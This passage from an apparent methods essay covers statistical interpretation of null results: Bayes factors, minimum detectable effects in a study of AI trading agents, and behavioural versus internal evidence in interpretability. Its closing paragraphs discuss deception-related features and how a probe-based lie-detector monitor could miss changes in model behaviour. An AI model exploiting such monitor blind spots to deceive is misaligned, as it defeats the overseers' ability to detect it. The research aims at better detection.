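where SE is the standard error of the observed effect. Chun and Elkins's figures imply a standard error of about 0.016. When σ is much larger than that, the factor is nearly proportional to σ. A researcher who expects enormous effects will therefore get stronger support for no effect from the same data, because a zero would surprise her more. She should justify the expected size before running the test, just as she would a margin.

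By the same formula, a null result from a small test is only weak evidence against an effect. If a test uses 50 matched pairs of robot episodes and 12% of the pairs differ in outcome, with equally many gains and losses, the standard error is 4.9 percentage points. For a researcher who expects losses of around 10 points, the Bayes factor in favour of no effect is then 2.3, which lowers an 80% belief in an effect only to about 64%. With 800 pairs, the factor is about 8 and the same belief falls to about 33%.

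### Nulls that could have found something

*Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, by Spyros Galanis, reports several null results that economic theory had predicted. In each of the 1,772 markets in the first round, three AI agents held different pieces of information and traded on the answer to a yes-or-no question. Theory predicts that the final price will approach the right answer whatever the starting price, and whether or not the agents can post comments, are given longer to trade, or are told to plan ahead.

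To find the minimum detectable effects, Galanis added a known effect to simulated results, ran the study's analysis on them, and repeated this 1,000 times for each effect size. The simulation kept results from the same team of agents correlated because the markets came from only twelve teams.

| Treatment | Smallest detectable change in average error | Galanis's reading of the null |
|---|---|---|
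| Comments | 0.8 | Informative |
| Longer trading | 2.0 to 2.1 | Informative |
| Instruction to plan ahead | 1.1 | Rules out only large effects |
| Starting price | Outside the range tested | Uninformative |

Galanis compares these figures with the standard deviation of the error, which is 11.8, and 2.0 is only about 17% of that. But the average error in the first round was 5.2, and the study would have had less than an 80% chance of detecting a one-third reduction in it from longer trading. Whether the null result is informative therefore depends on which comparison is used, and no margin was fixed in advance to settle this.

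A null result can be uninformative even when the minimum detectable effect is tiny. In the two easiest types of market, the instruction to plan ahead had a minimum detectable effect of 0.01 to 0.04 on the median error. But the median error was already zero, so the instruction could not reduce it, and Galanis therefore discounts those nulls. The starting price had no detectable effect overall, but in the hardest markets it changed the error of the worst performers by about 10.4, well above the minimum detectable effect of 3.5.

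The minimum detectable effect also has to be calculated for the comparison being interpreted. Chun and Elkins give a figure of 44 points, but this is for 20 responses in each condition. Their pooled comparison has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so its minimum detectable effect is about 2.2 points. Using the 44-point figure for that comparison would make their null result look worthless.

### Behaviour against internal evidence

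When the two kinds of evidence disagree, one reason to go by behaviour is that the claim is usually about behaviour. Almost any edit changes something inside a network, so a researcher who measures enough internal quantities will find one that changed. In Tiwari and colleagues' study, relying on the probe's reading would have ranked the features wrongly. The 16 features most aligned with the probe changed the reading three times as much as the shared features did, but flipped half as many answers.

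This arguably counts against the probe's reading but not against other internal measurements. The change in output probabilities put the three sets in the right order, and it also detects shifts too small to flip an answer. In two of the study's twelve categories, none of 70 answers flipped when the researchers removed the shared features. They suggest that the model's preference in those categories was too strong for removing 16 features to reverse it.

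Internal evidence can also matter because a test covers few situations. A feature that supports deception may do nothing on tasks where the model has no reason to deceive, just as the gripper signal does nothing when the bowl never slips. But this argument could be used to dismiss any null result unless the person making it can name a situation in which the feature should matter. They can then test the feature's effect on behaviour there.

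A divergence of 0.05 in the model's probabilities could be trivial or serious, depending on how much behaviour changes with it. Here it went with a flip rate of about 6%, and a divergence of 0.11 went with about 12%. Two sets of features are too few to establish a general relationship, but calibrating an internal measure against behaviour in this way, using interventions of known strength, would let researchers use it in place of behaviour when rollouts are scarce.

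How much weight to give the behavioural result and the internal evidence therefore depends largely on the power of the behavioural test. If the test has detected effects of the relevant size and now gives a narrow interval around zero, that result should outweigh a change in activations for claims about what the model does on those tasks. A null result from only a handful of episodes should barely weaken the internal evidence.

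Someone who wants to use the probe as a lie detector needs its reading to follow the model's behaviour, whether or not the features behind the reading cause that behaviour. Removing the shared features flipped 12% of answers but changed the reading by only 5%, so a monitor that relied on the reading might have missed much of the change in behaviour.
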